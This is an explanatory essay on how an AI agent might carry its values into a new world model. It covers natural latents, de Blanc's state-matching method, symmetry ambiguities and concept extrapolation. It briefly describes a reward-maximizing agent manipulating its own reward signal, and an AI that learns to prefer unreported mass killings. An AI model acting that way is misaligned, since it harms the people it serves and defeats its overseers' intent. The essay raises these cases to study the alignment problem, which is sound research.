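Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probability of everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains these observations with latent variables, quantities that it infers but doesn't observe. The essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice thinks a series of numbers comes from rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers just as well with a large neural network. If Alice cares about the die's bias, it isn't obvious that anything in Bob's model corresponds to it.

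Wentworth and Lorell trace the difficulty to Quine, who argued that theories with the same testable predictions can differ completely in their internal structure. It arises even in simple statistics, such as the common factor model, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Peeters (2026) studies this model in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*. Even when a researcher knows the number of factors and has chosen their orientation, the data don't fully determine the factors' values.

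Two conditions remove this indeterminacy.

Mediation means that the two parts, X₁ and X₂, are independent once the latent is known, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common. A die's bias mediates between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the later rolls from the earlier ones.

Redundancy means that an observer can work out the latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which you can tell from any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle.

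A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in two chunks far enough apart are nearly independent. Temperature is also the quantity de Blanc's agent was supposed to control when it lost its classical model of atoms.

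### The translation theorem

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in that agent's own model. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

The "if" part has a short proof when the conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means that Alice's latent Λ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂. Because Bob's latent mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value b of it, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So Λ has a single value for each b, which makes it a function of Bob's latent. Bob can find that value by applying f₁ to any X₁ that his model allows given b.

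For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell point out that X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. The same holds for X₂, so Bob may use either one as his latent. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to determine it from either part alone.

The "if" direction doesn't require Alice's latent to mediate. If she cares about something that can be determined from either part alone, it is a function of Bob's latent, even if it explains only some of what the parts have in common. Redundancy on her side and mediation on his are therefore enough to carry values from one model to the other.

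The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they fail in bits of entropy. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Let ε_med be the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that Bob's latent leaves unexplained, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that either part leaves open. Then

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(· | ·) is the uncertainty about one variable that remains once the other is known. One can see where the terms come from by splitting up the left-hand side. After learning Bob's latent and then X₁, an observer is still uncertain about Alice's latent by at most ε_red. What X₁ contributed in between is at most what it still shares with X₂, which is ε_med, plus what X₂ leaves open about her latent, which is at most another ε_red.

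### Two thousand coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority unless the bias is very close to one half. Averaged over all biases, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem implies that the bias determines this majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own majority with no uncertainty, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits.

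But the majority isn't a natural latent. Someone who knows that most flips in the first batch were heads still doesn't know whether the split was 510 to 490 or 900 to 100, and the second batch would help them find out. The two batches share roughly 3.9 bits of information. The table shows what happens if Carol tries to capture this information with different summaries of the first batch.

| Summary of the first batch | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
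|---|---|---|
| Which side won | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Share of heads, rounded down to a tenth | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 |

A coarse summary leaves much of the dependence unexplained, while a fine one contains details that can't be confirmed from the second batch. The rounded share comes closest to satisfying both conditions, but its errors aren't small. Someone who only wants to carry the rounded share over to another model can ignore its mediation error, and more flips will reduce its redundancy error towards zero.

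Whether a fact counts as redundant also depends on how the observer divides up the evidence. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, so if each of 1,000 rolls counts as a separate part of the world, the bias is far from redundant. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

### A looser kind of redundancy

An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, from March 2025, used a weaker condition and gave a weaker guarantee. A "stochastic" natural latent still mediates between the parts, but you need not be able to work it out from either one. The condition requires only that, once you have seen one part, the other adds no information about the latent.

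A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* uses a bathroom to illustrate the difference. The temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose both change at about the same temperature. After looking at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. You still don't know the temperature, only which side of the threshold it is on, and that fact is redundant in the strict sense.

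Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also a strict ("deterministic") one with comparable errors. This is easy to show when the conditions hold exactly. They announced a proof of the approximate case in August 2025 and rewrote their paper around the strict condition. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen then found that one step of the proof could introduce an error of any size, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). Wentworth and Lorell's post presenting the rewritten paper, also called *Natural Latents*, still marks the problem as open.

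That notice is out of date. A note at the top of the flawed proof now points to a computer-checked proof from August 2026. The new proof shows that the errors of the best strict latent total at most 1,771 times those of any stochastic latent, and others have since lowered the factor to below 100. In numerical searches with small examples, Harwood and Gillen never found a ratio much above 1.82. The size of the factor matters in practice because, if the stochastic errors total 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows strict errors of almost 1.8 bits, which is more than the information in a yes-or-no fact.

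The translation theorem assumes strict redundancy, so it doesn't depend on any of this. The doubt was about how often its conditions hold.

### Being home, and how one got there

Suppose Alice's utility is a function of Λ alone. If Λ is redundant, it is also a function of Bob's latent, so she can treat any two situations in Bob's model as equally good if they give the same Λ. Finding Λ requires only the two models and the division into X₁ and X₂, not her utility function.

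In the roads example, an agent starts on E, W or C with equal probability, and the two observations are its positions one and two steps later. Home (H) and lost (L) are permanent states, so either observation shows whether the agent got home, and once that is known, neither observation adds information. Being home is therefore an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect something similar in any process where one component of the state almost certainly persists and everything else is thoroughly mixed.

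Now suppose Alice's latent is the road the agent took, which has three possible values, and Bob's is only whether the journey went well. They make identical predictions about the two observations. Alice's concept of being home is a function of Bob's latent, but her concept of having taken road E is not. The initial uncertainty about the road is about 1.58 bits. An observation after arrival leaves 0.67 bits, because nothing at home shows whether the agent came by E or W.

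Under reward 1, the value of a road depends only on whether it leads home. A distance that is 0 between E and W, and 1 between either of them and C, meets the guarantee with K = 9 and can be built without seeing the reward. But it treats E and W as identical, so it doesn't cover reward 2. There is also no limit on how much the omitted facts can affect the values, whereas the successor-measure distance came with a bound on the reward for a single visit.

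The assumption is thus that values depend only on Λ. The similarity then satisfies separation for every reward that meets this assumption, and it does not indicate whether being home is good or bad.

The choice of observations is part of the assumption. If two cameras photograph the agent on the road before it arrives, and X₁ and X₂ are the two photographs, then the road is a natural latent and the assumption covers reward 2. The same is true if road E leaves red dust on the agent's boots and coat, and one observation is of the boots and the other of the coat. Dust on the boots alone is not enough, because Bob could then treat it as a chance event that needs no explanation, and his latent would still mediate.

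With approximate latents, the guarantee is also weaker in kind, because it limits only the average error, while the value-continuity guarantee covers every pair of states. By a standard inequality, the best guess about a variable is wrong with probability at most half the variable's remaining entropy in bits. For the coin's 0.058 bits, that is 2.9 percent. If the utilities at stake differ by at most 10, the average error is at most 0.29. But a disaster that happens once in a thousand cases contributes only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so a translation can be accurate to within that amount and still miss the disaster completely.

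### When the predictions differ

Alice and Bob have to agree exactly about the two observations, but an agent usually replaces its model because the old one made a wrong prediction. Near agreement is not enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no correlation to explain. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

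The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two sets of predictions, is only about 50 bits for the two agents, roughly the evidence needed to turn one view into the other. Yet their latents differ by a million bits. Longer messages can make the ratio arbitrarily large, so a small divergence doesn't make latents translatable.

The essay's partial repair is to construct the latents by a random procedure that redraws each part of the world given the other. In the channel example, the agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the observations, although the latents themselves still differ by a million bits. The essay also gives a general bound, which it calls mediocre and which gets worse as the number of variables grows.

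A reader of the essay doubted that this is a defect, because a short paper reporting one decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, and a theory of concepts should allow for that. This seems right as a description of how people learn, but it means the theorem gives no protection when a small amount of evidence overturns a world model.

In milder cases it does help, because the agents only have to agree about X₁ and X₂. They may have learned from different sources and disagree about the rest of the world, according to a reply under *Why Care About Natural Latents?*. De Blanc's agent could find that quantum physics corrects its predictions about single atoms but does not change its thermometer readings. If the new model also explains why thermometers in different corners of the room agree, temperature is still a function of the new variables.

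Wentworth and Lorell think different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the candidate meanings. Researchers also find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and can often merge parts of separately trained networks. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts have in common and the largest that can be worked out from each part, so it should be useful both to a predictor with little memory and to one that can't rely on any single input.

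Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Today's networks learn from photographs and texts that people made for human purposes and at a human scale, and similar data may be enough to produce similar concepts. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that certain simple networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, even when they differ in size and training data. But most equally good solutions lack this property. The networks reach the ones that have it because they are trained with stochastic gradient descent, and Ziyin and Chuang count at least six ways the result can fail. An agent built or trained differently might not end up with the same concepts.

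The theorem itself doesn't require convergence. Bob's latent can be as strange as he likes, provided that it mediates.

### The pointers problem

Whether any of this helps with human values depends on whether people value redundantly recorded facts. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay from 2020, argues that they at least value latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from the light that reaches their eyes, and not about the light itself. They cared about trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They also want their friends to be happy, not just to seem happy. An AI meant to serve such values has to find out what, if anything, the variables in a person's model correspond to in its own model or in the world. According to a review published with the essay, this closely resembles de Blanc's problem, with a person and an AI in place of one agent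 before and after its crisis.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* proposes natural latents as a way to make the connection. If a variable that a person values is natural in that person's model, and the AI's latent mediates between the same observations, then the AI's latent must encode that variable. According to the essay, everyday concepts such as cars and trees are more complicated and probably combine several latents, each natural over different observations. The theorem therefore covers only the simplest concepts, and the proposal is a plan for building more complicated ones from simpler ones.

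It is easy to find facts that people value but that leave few traces, and *The Pointers Problem* gives several examples. You may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, and never find out. In a discussion of the essay's origins, its author imagines customers paying to have their names etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that then leaves the solar system. If someone removed the plaque at the last minute, the customers might never know, but they would have reason to be upset.

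A defender can reply that X₁ and X₂ need not be things the customers will ever see. The plaque reflects light in many directions, and two technicians may remember it. The missing person's happiness affects their neighbours and their health. The theorem requires only that both models make the same predictions about these traces. This answers the charge that redundancy limits value to what the valuer can check, but some facts lose their other traces or never leave any. After both technicians have died, the plaque is the only remaining record of itself, and whether someone kept a private promise may have left no second record even at the time. Few people would say that such a fact stops mattering when the records run out, just as the owner of road E's reward still cares about the road after the agent reaches home.

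Redundancy also doesn't distinguish what people value from things that usually go along with it. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in it, which they mostly see in pictures of news broadcasts. The AI may conclude that they dislike news of mass killings and prefer worlds where the killings go unreported. The killings leave graves and missing relatives, while the news coverage leaves thousands of nearly identical reports, so the coverage is, if anything, more redundant. The theorem would translate either variable faithfully into the AI's model, but someone still has to say which one matters. Wentworth and Lorell grant that even after a theorem like theirs, two speakers have to work out which natural latents their words refer to.

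A different difficulty arises when people are wrong about the facts. The essay asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. Suppose this person hears knocking in the walls at night, finds the radiators cold in the morning, and blames an unhappy ghost for both. A plumber predicts both too, but attributes them to air in the pipes. The person can tell from either sign whether the ghost is unhappy, and the air accounts for the connection between the signs. All the conditions hold, so in the plumber's model the ghost's unhappiness is a function of the air in the pipes.

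This translation works quite well for beliefs, since it shows what the person was detecting all along. Applied to values, however, it would have the person bleed the radiators to comfort the ghost. Someone who learned the plumber's explanation might want the radiators fixed for warmth, but would be unlikely to keep caring about the air for the ghost's sake. The theorem ensures that the new model preserves the distinction between a happy and an unhappy ghost, but the person may no longer have a reason to care about it.

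## Carrying a utility function into a new ontology by matching dynamics

The translation theorem for natural latents covers only values that depend on redundantly recorded facts. De Blanc's 2011 method makes no assumption about which facts matter. It matches states in the old and new models that behave alike, without using the utility function, and then gives each new state the utility of the old state it matches. If the method worked for every goal, step 4 of the argument would be wrong about changes of ontology.

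De Blanc assumes that programmers write the utility function by hand, which they can do only in an ontology they understand. They also want the agent to adopt better ontologies, because an agent that can't is not very powerful. The programmers could avoid the resulting crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, always maximizes the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc objects that people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal.

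### How the map works

De Blanc's ontologies are finite sets of states that the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives an observation with probabilities that depend on the state. The old and new ontologies must have the same actions and observations, which de Blanc treats as fixed by the agent's body.

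The map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and the new state's utility is the average utility of the old states under this distribution. A second map, called ψ here, goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for names, φ should be an isomorphism, a one-to-one match that preserves all the probabilities. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

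To find the maps, a program minimizes the following score:

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the transition probabilities for action x in the old and new models, A₀ and A₁ are the observation probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over states. The product ψT₀ˣφ is a detour through the old model. It translates a new state into old terms, predicts the result of action x there, and translates the prediction back. If the detour always gives the same prediction as the new model itself, the first term is zero. The second term tests the detour in the other direction, and the last two compare predicted observations. (The printed formula composes the maps differently in the last two terms, but those matrices don't fit together, so this version follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

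### A corridor with one more cell

De Blanc tested the method on one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end, or perhaps, "stretching plausibility a bit", stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected.

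The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several solutions that no small step could improve, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. In that run, each end cell and the cell next to it match their old counterparts. The new middle cell matches each of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The right end therefore has utility 1 and every other cell has 0, as de Blanc had hoped.

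De Blanc's utility corresponds to reward in an MDP, since it measures how good it is to be in a state now. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the right end, and γ is 0.9. It could carry over either its rewards or its values to the new ontology.

| New cell, from the left | Reward carried over | Value computed from it in the new model | Old value carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
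| 1 | 0 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The old values are too high on the left because they were computed for a shorter walk. An agent that carries over only the reward and plans again avoids this error.

Goals in the middle of the corridor carry over less exactly. If the agent's goal had been the second of the four cells, the new second cell would have utility 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. Translating this utility back into the four-cell model, as an agent might if it changed its mind, gives 0.85 for the second cell and 0.14 for the third. Another round trip gives about 0.74 and 0.24. These round trips don't change the goal of standing at the right end.

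De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says the computation is not feasible for large ontologies. He hopes to start a discussion of the subject, and he leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the models use different time steps, or when states vary continuously.

LessWrong readers had two main complaints about Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. One thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for an algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when its two arguments are swapped, and whether an agent using it would behave erratically as it moved between ontologies. De Blanc's total score doesn't have this asymmetry, because swapping the old and new models, along with φ and ψ, only reorders the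 terms. The gradual blurring in the corridor occurs instead because four cells and five cells don't match exactly, so each translation loses something.

### Every match can have a twin

A more serious problem arises when the new model has a symmetry, a way of exchanging its states that leaves all its probabilities unchanged. For every match, there is then another that fits equally well. This report gives a short proof.

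Let σ be such an exchange. Under any action, the probability of moving from σ(s) to σ(t) equals the probability of moving from s to t, and σ(s) produces the same observations as s. For any pair of maps φ and ψ, the twin of φ applies σ to each new state and then applies φ, while the twin of ψ applies ψ and then undoes σ.

1. The twin's prediction for s, by way of the old model, is the original prediction for σ(s) with the exchange undone. The new model's own prediction for s is likewise its prediction for σ(s) with the exchange undone. The twin therefore has the same error at s as the original has at σ(s), and the errors add up to the same total.
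2. On a detour from the old model through the new one, the twin undoes σ on the way in and applies it on the way out. Because σ changes none of the new model's probabilities, the detour gives the same prediction as before.
3. All four terms of the score are therefore the same for both matches.

The twin gives s the utility that the original gives σ(s), and neither this score nor any other that depends only on structure can show which of them is right. If a method that uses only structure gives a single answer, exchanging the states must leave that answer unchanged, so s and σ(s) must have the same utility. For the same reason, de Blanc's first two requirements conflict when two isomorphic models have a symmetry, because a map that ignores names has to treat s and σ(s) alike, but an isomorphism has to send them to different states.

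Now add a second cliff road, D. E and W lead home (H), and C and D lead to being lost (L), so swapping E, W and H with C, D and L changes no transition. Suppose the agent has reward 1 in an old model of these six states, and its new model has the same six states without their names. Eight one-to-one matches between the two models reproduce the transitions perfectly. Four match home with home, and the other four match home with being lost.

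If the agent averages over all eight matches, home and being lost each get a reward of 0.5. Each is then worth 5, and each of the four roads is worth 4.5, so the agent no longer prefers any road. If it picks one match at random, it has an even chance of trying to get lost as single-mindedly as it used to try to get home. De Blanc's program would in effect pick at random, because its random starting point would determine which match it found.

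Averaging does preserve part of the goal. Reward 1 is the sum of two rewards, one that pays 0.5 both at home and when lost, and one that pays 0.5 at home and −0.5 when lost. The average keeps the first, which the exchange leaves unchanged, and deletes the second. An agent that only wanted to settle somewhere permanent would lose nothing. (A table of value differences has a similar ambiguity of sign.)

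Without road D, the exchange is impossible because two roads lead home and only one leads to being lost. The only isomorphisms then leave H and L in place. But de Blanc's score doesn't require a one-to-one match, so a wrong match can still score perfectly. In one such match, the new C stands for the old E, and the old E and W are both translated back to the new C. The new E and W stand for the old C, which ψ translates back to the new E, and H and L trade places. Every detour then gives the right prediction, so the score is zero, and the method doesn't distinguish home from being lost even in the original five-state world.

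Detailed models of the physical world are probably too irregular to have exact symmetries, but an agent's model also contains errors. If the wrong match scores only slightly worse than the right one, a small error in the new model can make the wrong one score better. Even when an irregularity determines the match, it may have nothing to do with what made a state good. With one-to-one matching, for example, the agent on the five-state roads would recognize home by the number of roads leading there.

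### Ways to break the tie

The problem does not arise in the corridor because the agent's actions and observations keep their meaning. Reversing the corridor would swap its two ends, but also the effects of moving left and right. A match that paired the new right end with the old left end would predict that a step to the right leads away from the right end, but the agent actually stays put there. An agent that had lost its sight could therefore still match the ends correctly. If it also had new motors and no longer knew which command moved it left, the reversed match would be as good as the correct one.

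Knowing what an action does is information about how the agent's body works. It isn't information about value, because an agent that wanted to stand at the left end could use the same knowledge. De Blanc's method assumes this knowledge by fixing the list of actions.

Shared observations work in much the same way. Suppose a lamp is on at home and nowhere else. A match that swaps home with being lost then gives probability zero to an observation that is certain, so its score is infinite. Even a lamp that is on 60 percent of the time at home and 40 percent of the time when lost breaks the tie, because only matches that pair home with home then score zero. Like the left and right commands, the lamp is neither good nor bad in itself. But the score adds observation errors to transition errors, so transition errors can outweigh a cue this weak if the new model also changes the transitions.

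Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, bases the goal itself on observations. She starts from a case where two states differ in reward but not in anything the agent could ever observe. Two hypotheses about that world imply opposite actions, and the agent can't learn from experience which is true. An agent is in the same position if it doesn't know which of two symmetrical states is home and has no lamp to tell them apart.

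Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to "instrumental states", which consist of the probabilities of everything the agent would observe under every possible course of action. Such rewards are defined in every ontology that predicts observations, so they still apply when the agent changes its model. The rewards must vary continuously, and an even chance of two states must be worth the average of the two. She proves that for any such reward there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state it started in.

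With the lamp, reward 1 is such a reward. Reward 2 isn't if roads E and W look the same, because from either road the agent sees darkness now and the lamp from the next step on. Without the lamp, all six states are a single instrumental state, and only constant rewards qualify. The restriction also affects goals that outlast the agent. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that may have to stop a bullet with its own body. If the robot receives the same signal forever after its destruction, whatever happens outside, its reward can't depend on whether the person it was guarding survived. Programmers who start with a reward defined in one ontology still have to convert it into Kosoy's form.

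The agent can also break the tie by identifying a single state in both models. If it is at home when it changes models and knows which new state it is in, only the four correct matches remain. *What's a good ontology* (2015) observes that people build each ontology relative to the one before. An agent that revises its model gradually can keep most of its states identified throughout.

The number of such facts the agent needs depends on its goal. Choosing among the eight matches takes three yes-or-no answers. For reward 1, the agent needs only one answer, which tells it which permanent state is home. Reward 2 also gives a reward on road E, so the agent needs a second answer to tell E from W. It never needs to tell C from D. None of these answers specifies what is good, and an agent with the opposite goal could use the same ones. But anyone supplying only the necessary answers has to know which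 differences matter to the agent. An instruction such as "the state with the larger number is the good one" would also break the tie, but it would be information about value.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) builds this kind of identification into the goal. The designer describes the objects that matter, and the agent looks for structures in its learned model that fit the description. If none fit, the agent fails or keeps searching. "A state that the agent never leaves" would fit both being home and being lost, so a usable description has to include the lamp or something else that distinguishes them.

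### A distance that compares both rewards

The generalized bisimulation metric avoids the tie by using rewards. Tao and colleagues apply the ordinary metric's formula to a state s in one MDP and a state s′ in another. The reward term becomes |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)|, where R₁ and R₂ are the two MDPs' reward functions. The rest of the formula and the proof of the value bound carry over. In the six-state world, with reward 1 in both models, the old home is at distance 0 from the new home and 10 from the new state of being lost.

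Their bound on the cost of reusing a policy supposes that in each new state s′ the agent acts as its old policy would in some old state f(s′). The largest loss in value is then at most

2/(1 − γ) · max d(f(s′), s′) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · (the policy's largest loss in the old model).

At γ = 0.9 the two factors are 20 and 19. If the old policy was optimal and every new state is within 0.1 of its counterpart, the agent loses at most 2. The distance also obeys a triangle inequality across three MDPs, so an agent that goes through several models can bound the total difference by adding the distances.

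They tested the bounds on random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials for each of nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9. An earlier measure of distance between MDPs failed to bound the loss from transferring a policy, while the new bound held. When they merged half the states or added noise to the transition probabilities, the new error bounds were much tighter than those from the ordinary bisimulation metric.

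In all these trials, both worlds came with rewards. The same is true of one use Tao and colleagues suggest, predicting how well a robot trained in simulation will do in the real world, because the robot's designers know what they want it to achieve in both. An agent in an ontological crisis has only R₁ and no rewards for its new ontology.

The agent can't just fill in the missing rewards. Omitting the reward term makes every distance zero, as it did within a single MDP. Setting R₂ to zero puts every new state at distance 0 from L and 10 from H, which treats nothing in the new model as worth having. The agent could instead copy its rewards across a match, setting R₂(s′) = R₁(f(s′)). If the match preserves the transitions, all matched states are then at distance zero, and the theorem guarantees that an optimal old policy loses nothing. But this holds for the wrong match as well as the right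 one, because the loss is measured against the copied rewards. The same guarantee could therefore cover a policy that takes the agent home or one that gets it lost, depending on the match.

The designers could instead assume that rewards vary smoothly with a given distance g between old and new states, such as one that compares what the agent observes in each. They could make the same kind of assumption for a new task, where the agent can later check it against the task's own reward. In a crisis there may be no independent R₂ to check it against, in which case the assumption is partly a decision about what the agent will care about.

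### When nothing in the new model fits

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that objects we value sometimes turn out not to be part of "better" models of the world. De Blanc's method can't report this, because it assigns every new state a distribution over old states, and therefore a utility, however poor the match. A designer could have the agent stop and ask for help when the match scores badly, but a good score doesn't show that the new model still contains the valued object.

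The essay *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, on LessWrong, argues that some values are hard to keep once one understands them. People who object to betting may find that every decision is a kind of bet, and someone who stops believing that God exists will find faith in God hard to endorse. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis replies that real values survive such changes in understanding. A believer who loses faith may have valued things that came with it, such as a sense of purpose, and can now pursue them directly. Or they may have valued an accurate picture of the world and thought that God was part of it. People didn't stop valuing each other when they learned that humans are made of atoms and have no immortal souls. Ruthenis even suggests that a value may be defined by its robustness to these changes. That would make the claim that real values survive true by definition, and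 it would leave open how much of what people now care about counts as a value.

Other readers doubt that the believer's case is so simple. A child who finds there is no cake still values cake, but for many believers God is what makes other things good, so losing God does more than remove one thing they value. One reader thinks the believer and the later unbeliever are the same person but different agents, because the believer would not accept the unbeliever as an heir. Another thinks a deity can remain central to someone's thinking after they accept that it does not physically exist, much as mathematicians reason about infinite numbers that correspond to nothing physical.

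The hardest example in the discussion is a robot that values only pleasant experiences and then learns that no being in its universe has any experiences. Ruthenis accepts that the universe is worthless to this robot but denies that the robot's values have changed. De Blanc's method would probably give a different answer. In the robot's old model, pleasure has causes and effects, such as eating and smiling. If the new model contains states with the same causes and effects but no experience, those states best match the old ones and inherit the utility of pleasure. The robot would carry on as before. Someone who thinks that pleasure consists in its causes and effects would approve, but the robot has just concluded that pleasure doesn't consist in them. Matching by dynamics therefore requires assuming an answer to a question about value that the transitions don't settle.

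A match can also fail because an old state has several successors. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Armstrong gives the example of temperature. The everyday idea that "it feels hot today" has led both to the physicist's definition, in terms of energy and entropy, and to the study of how people feel heat. Inertial mass, by contrast, had only one real successor when relativity replaced Newton's physics. De Blanc's map gives the same utility to two successors that match the same old state, so it can't be used to choose between them.

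Armstrong proposes that the agent list the candidates. In his example, an AI learns its reward from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Once the AI can change the text, the word may no longer match the face. The AI should notice that its reward could now depend on either one, and propose both. Armstrong and his colleagues have published an image-classification benchmark for this task. It comes closer to a crisis in a learned model than de Blanc's corridor or the random worlds of Tao and colleagues, where no agent had to learn a new representation. But it tests whether an AI can find the candidates, and choosing between them still requires more information about what people want.

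The number of candidates depends on what the AI sees. Armstrong describes pictures that show one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but every curve of either digit could also be used to classify the pictures. Pictures with a zero above a one separate the upper digit from the lower. Pictures that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another would separate other features. New unlabelled data can therefore show the AI which of its concepts no longer coincide.

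Armstrong says no theory shows that extending human values in this way must succeed or that it must fail. He cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success, even though the result contradicted what the phrase's writers had intended. In his view, people have never had a single well-defined utility function, only pieces of values that fit the situations they know or can imagine. If he is right, a person choosing between two new concepts that could each replace an old one may have no existing preference between them, and would have to form one.
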